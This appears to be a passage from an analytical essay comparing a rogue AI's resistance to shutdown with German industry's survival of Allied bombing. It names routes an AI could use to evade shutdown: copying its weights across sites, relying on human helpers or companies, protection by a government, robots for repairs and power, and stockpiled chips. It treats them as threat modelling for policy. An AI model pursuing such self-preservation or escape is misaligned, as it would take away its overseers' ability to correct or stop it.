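The comparison understates an AI's resilience in other ways. Weights can be copied to many sites, so destroying one copy leaves the others intact, and the work can move between sites without stopping. German firms lost weeks of production when they moved a machine tool to a forest workshop. They also needed more managers and inspectors for every site they added. An AI might do much of that supervision itself, although it would still need people to install and repair the machines.

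The Allies could also accept enormous damage to German civilian life. A government acting against an AI would be shutting down machines that its own hospitals, banks and armed forces use. That might make officials hesitate, especially early on, when the danger is uncertain but a small shutdown could still succeed. The Allies also shared an enemy and, by 1944, a reasonably unified command. Stopping a worldwide AI might require the United States and China to cooperate while each suspects the other of having caused the crisis.

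### Human helpers and robots

An AI that gained human helpers would be closer to Germany's position. A few people could rent equipment and make repairs for it, but the police could arrest them. A company could give it much more, including lawyers to contest a seizure. In the European exercises described by RAND, the state had publicly supported the company behind the troublesome model, so it could not act against the company without admitting a failure of its own.

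The situation would change most if a government protected the AI. Outsiders could no longer rely on lawful seizure or orders to the owner, and would have to use sabotage or force. The government could repair its data centres, defend them and give them priority for power and chips, as the Fighter Staff did for aircraft factories. The figures from Leuna would then be much more relevant, because the attackers would have to attack repeatedly. They would still have large sites to target if the government wanted to train new models.

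Robots would reduce the AI's need for people more gradually. The first useful ones might replace failed servers or repair cables in existing buildings. That would let the AI keep a site running after the staff had left, but not if someone cut the power from outside. Robots that could also operate power stations would remove that weakness. To replace its chips, the AI would eventually also need to run mines, chemical plants, chip factories and robot factories. Until then, it would depend on stocks that people had made.

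Those stocks could last for years, so an AI would not need a complete industry of its own to be dangerous. Vermeer assumes that the worst kind of rogue AI could already survive without human maintainers, and warns that shielded robots might keep working after an electromagnetic pulse had crippled the people fighting them. RAND researchers studying advanced AI combined with robotics found no simple regulation that would limit risky cases without holding back useful ones.
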